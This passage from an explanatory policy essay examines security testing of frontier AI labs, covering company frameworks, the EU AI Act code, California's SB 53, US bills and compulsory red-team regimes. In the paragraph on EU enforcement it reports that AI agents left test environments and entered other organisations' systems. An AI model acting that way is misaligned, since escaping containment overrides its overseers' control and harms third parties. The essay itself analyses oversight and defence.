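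SaferAI, a non-profit that rates companies' risk management, scored all twelve policies against 65 criteria in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. Anthropic came first with 34%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted its rivals' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so impossible standards are not the only reason for the low marks. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero for involving internal auditors. However, SaferAI scored documents, and a company may do more or less than it writes down.

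The same study found that companies often reserve the right to decide later, with phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate", and that some commitments have weakened over time. In May 2025, for example, Anthropic amended a footnote in its policy while raising its defences to a level it called the ASL-3 Security Standard. The standard had previously excluded only the most sophisticated insiders working for a state. After the amendment, it excluded all insiders working for a state, as well as other sophisticated insiders. Anthropic recorded the change publicly, and may have judged correctly that it could not yet stop such people. But a red team playing such an insider could then have stolen the model weights without showing any breach of the policy.

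A company can do this because it sets its own policy. Anthropic (2026) calls its policy a "voluntary framework". In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi argues that the 2026 rewrite leaves almost no meaningful commitments about when to release a model, because the company only has to make an argument that it finds convincing. His complaint is about releases, but a promise of "appropriate" security testing has the same weakness.

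### What the law requires in Europe and California

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on companies whose general-purpose models could cause large-scale harm. A company can show that it complies by signing a code of practice, and must then send the EU's AI Office a safety framework that meets the code's criteria. A company that does not sign must show in another way that it complies.

The code asks each company to define a security goal that states which attackers its defences should stop. These must include insiders, outsiders who do not work for a state, and any other attackers the company should expect. This resembles RAND's question about operational capacity, but the code leaves each company to decide the hardest part, which is whether to expect attacks from the most capable states. A company that persuades itself these states will not attack does not have to plan for them.

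Under the code, companies should also provide evidence that their defences meet the goal. The measures include regular reviews by independent outsiders, frequent red-teaming and bug bounties for public-facing systems. This is the clearest official request so far for attacks on a lab itself. However, the measures apply only "as necessary", and the code does not set how long an attack should last or how often one should happen. European law, by contrast, requires banks to undergo an attack of at least twelve weeks on their live systems every three years.

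Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, whose agents had left test environments and entered other organisations' systems. Some lawyers think the law's research exemption covers such tests, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026).

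California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies mainly on disclosure. It requires the largest developers to publish and follow a framework that describes how they protect unreleased model weights against theft and tampering by insiders or outsiders, and how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the measures against them. The law doesn't require simulated attacks on the company, and it lets the company redact parts of what it publishes to protect trade secrets or security.

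A company that breaks its own framework faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation, but *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. This gives companies a reason to be vague. If the imagined lab promised a twelve-week attack by outsiders every year and skipped one, the state could easily prove it, whereas a promise of "appropriate independent assessments" would leave the state arguing about what was appropriate. The fine is also small compared with the hundreds of millions of dollars it costs to train a frontier model.

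SB 53 also requires companies to report critical safety incidents to California. The theft of model weights counts as one only if it leads to death or injury, so this provision doesn't require a lab to report other thefts.

### Bills before the US Congress

No federal law yet requires American labs to let anyone test their security in this way. By 4 December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals, which Transformer compares in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would create a regulator in the Department of Commerce, provide for evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. All three would leave stronger state laws in place.

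- **The FRONTIER Act**, from Representative Lori Trahan, would set no binding federal safety standards.
- **The MONITOR Act**, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require approval before a company releases an advanced model.
- **The SAFE AI Act**, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for some harm that their models cause to others.

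Approval before release comes too late for much of what a security exercise is meant to protect, because a thief can steal a model as soon as it exists, and a lab may never release its best one.

Evaluators who work inside the company could see more, but like auditors, they would watch the lab rather than attack it, and staff would know they were there. The powers in the final bill would determine whether they could order a red team exercise. Foreign spies would also have good reason to recruit them.

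Most of the draft bill's measures would start 18 months after it became law. If Congress enacted it in early 2027, they would start in mid-2028, when the task force behind the SL5 draft wants labs to be able to withstand attacks by the most capable states.

### Whether testing should be compulsory

Other American industries have tried both voluntary and compulsory security rules. Mitch and colleagues at RAND compared seven such regimes by their own count, although one of their tables lists eight. The regimes cover chemical plants, nuclear power, the electricity grid, health records, payment cards and government contractors. The researchers used these cases to outline four ways to govern the security of AI developers, and rated each.

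| Approach | How somebody would test the lab | Security achieved | Likely compliance | Burden on companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A law for developers of high-risk models | Inspections, audits and penetration tests by the government | High | High | High |
| A condition for selling to federal agencies | Regular scans for flaws and periodic outside audits | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Certification by an industry body | Regular scans for flaws and periodic outside audits | Medium to low | Medium to low | Low |
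| Self-regulation with government help | Government tests for companies that want them | Low | Low | Low |

The ratings are judgements, because too little information about companies' actual security was public for Mitch and colleagues to establish which existing regime works best. They also interviewed only 17 people, few of whom worked at AI labs at the time.

Other industries provide stronger evidence than the ratings against relying on a company's word. For years the American health department mostly let hospitals and insurers assess their own protection of patients' records. When it began to audit a sample of them, it found that many lacked basic safeguards. Defence contractors could also certify their own cybersecurity, until audits in 2019 found that some did not require a second proof of identity at login. Many contractors now need an outside assessment to win work. Some electricity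 companies did not follow their industry's voluntary standards, and Congress made the standards enforceable after a huge blackout in 2003.

These companies did not necessarily lie. A security team may honestly believe that its controls work, so somebody from outside has to check.

But a compulsory regime can fail too, usually because the agency enforcing it lacks staff or attention. The number of investigators at the health department fell by 30% between 2010 and 2023, while complaints and data breaches rose. The department responsible for chemical plants did not update its cybersecurity guidance for more than ten years. Its legal authority then expired in 2023, so it can no longer enforce the rules. An AI regulator would also have to compete with the labs for staff.

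Rules that list exact measures are clear and easy to enforce, but they carry a particular risk of **box-ticking**, in which a company completes the list and assumes it is safe. Tests can also become a formality. In the payment card industry, some approved scanning tools missed known flaws, and companies with serious weaknesses still received certificates.

A red team exercise offers some protection against this because it tests whether the attacker gets the file rather than whether the lab followed a list. But if a law required only an annual exercise, labs would have an incentive to buy the cheapest one. The law would need to specify at least the class of attacker, the length of the attack and who chooses the team. Inspectors would also need to read the full report to see what the lab had excluded.

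**The cost to small firms** is a more serious objection in other industries than in frontier AI. Companies with fewer than 50 employees told researchers that the security rules for defence contractors kept them out of the market, partly because they had no security staff and had to keep paying for updates, assessments and training. A $10 million red team contract would ruin a start-up, but it would be a minor expense for a company that spends hundreds of millions on a training run.

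Mitch and colleagues would therefore base a developer's duties on how much computing it uses to train a model. In their example, the government would run penetration tests on developers that used more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers that used between 10²³ and 10²⁶ would have yearly audits, and those that used less could certify themselves.

The lower threshold looks too low, since GPT-3 passed it in 2020 and a small company could now pass it with a model that no foreign state would try to steal. Over time, dangerous models would fall below the upper threshold. If the computing needed for a given level of performance keeps halving every eight months, a developer could match today's 10²⁶ model in 32 months with a sixteenth of the computing, and would then face only an audit. A regulator would have to revise the thresholds often or also consider what a model can do.

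Mandatory testing is easiest to justify for the few frontier labs, because much of the damage from a stolen or sabotaged model would fall on people who never dealt with the lab. There are also few enough of these labs that an AI regulator could send a good red team to each one every year, whereas the health department has to supervise more than a million organisations.

In a sketch of a compulsory regime, Mitch and colleagues suggest fines that start at $10 million for the worst failures and are capped at a share of the company's revenue. The effect of such fines would depend heavily on what the regulator punished. A lab that was fined whenever a red team succeeded would have a strong incentive to hide weaknesses from the testers and argue for a narrow scope. Existing regulators mostly avoid this problem by ordering repairs first and keeping penalties for serious, repeated or deliberate violations.

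The sketch follows the same order, with 30 days to repair a critical failure and 90 for a moderate one. A lab would also report every quarter how quickly it detected and responded to incidents, and the regulator would publish a yearly summary without naming companies. If a lab's red team got the dummy file out, the regulator would require a repair by a fixed date, and the lab would risk a fine only if it missed the date or concealed the result.
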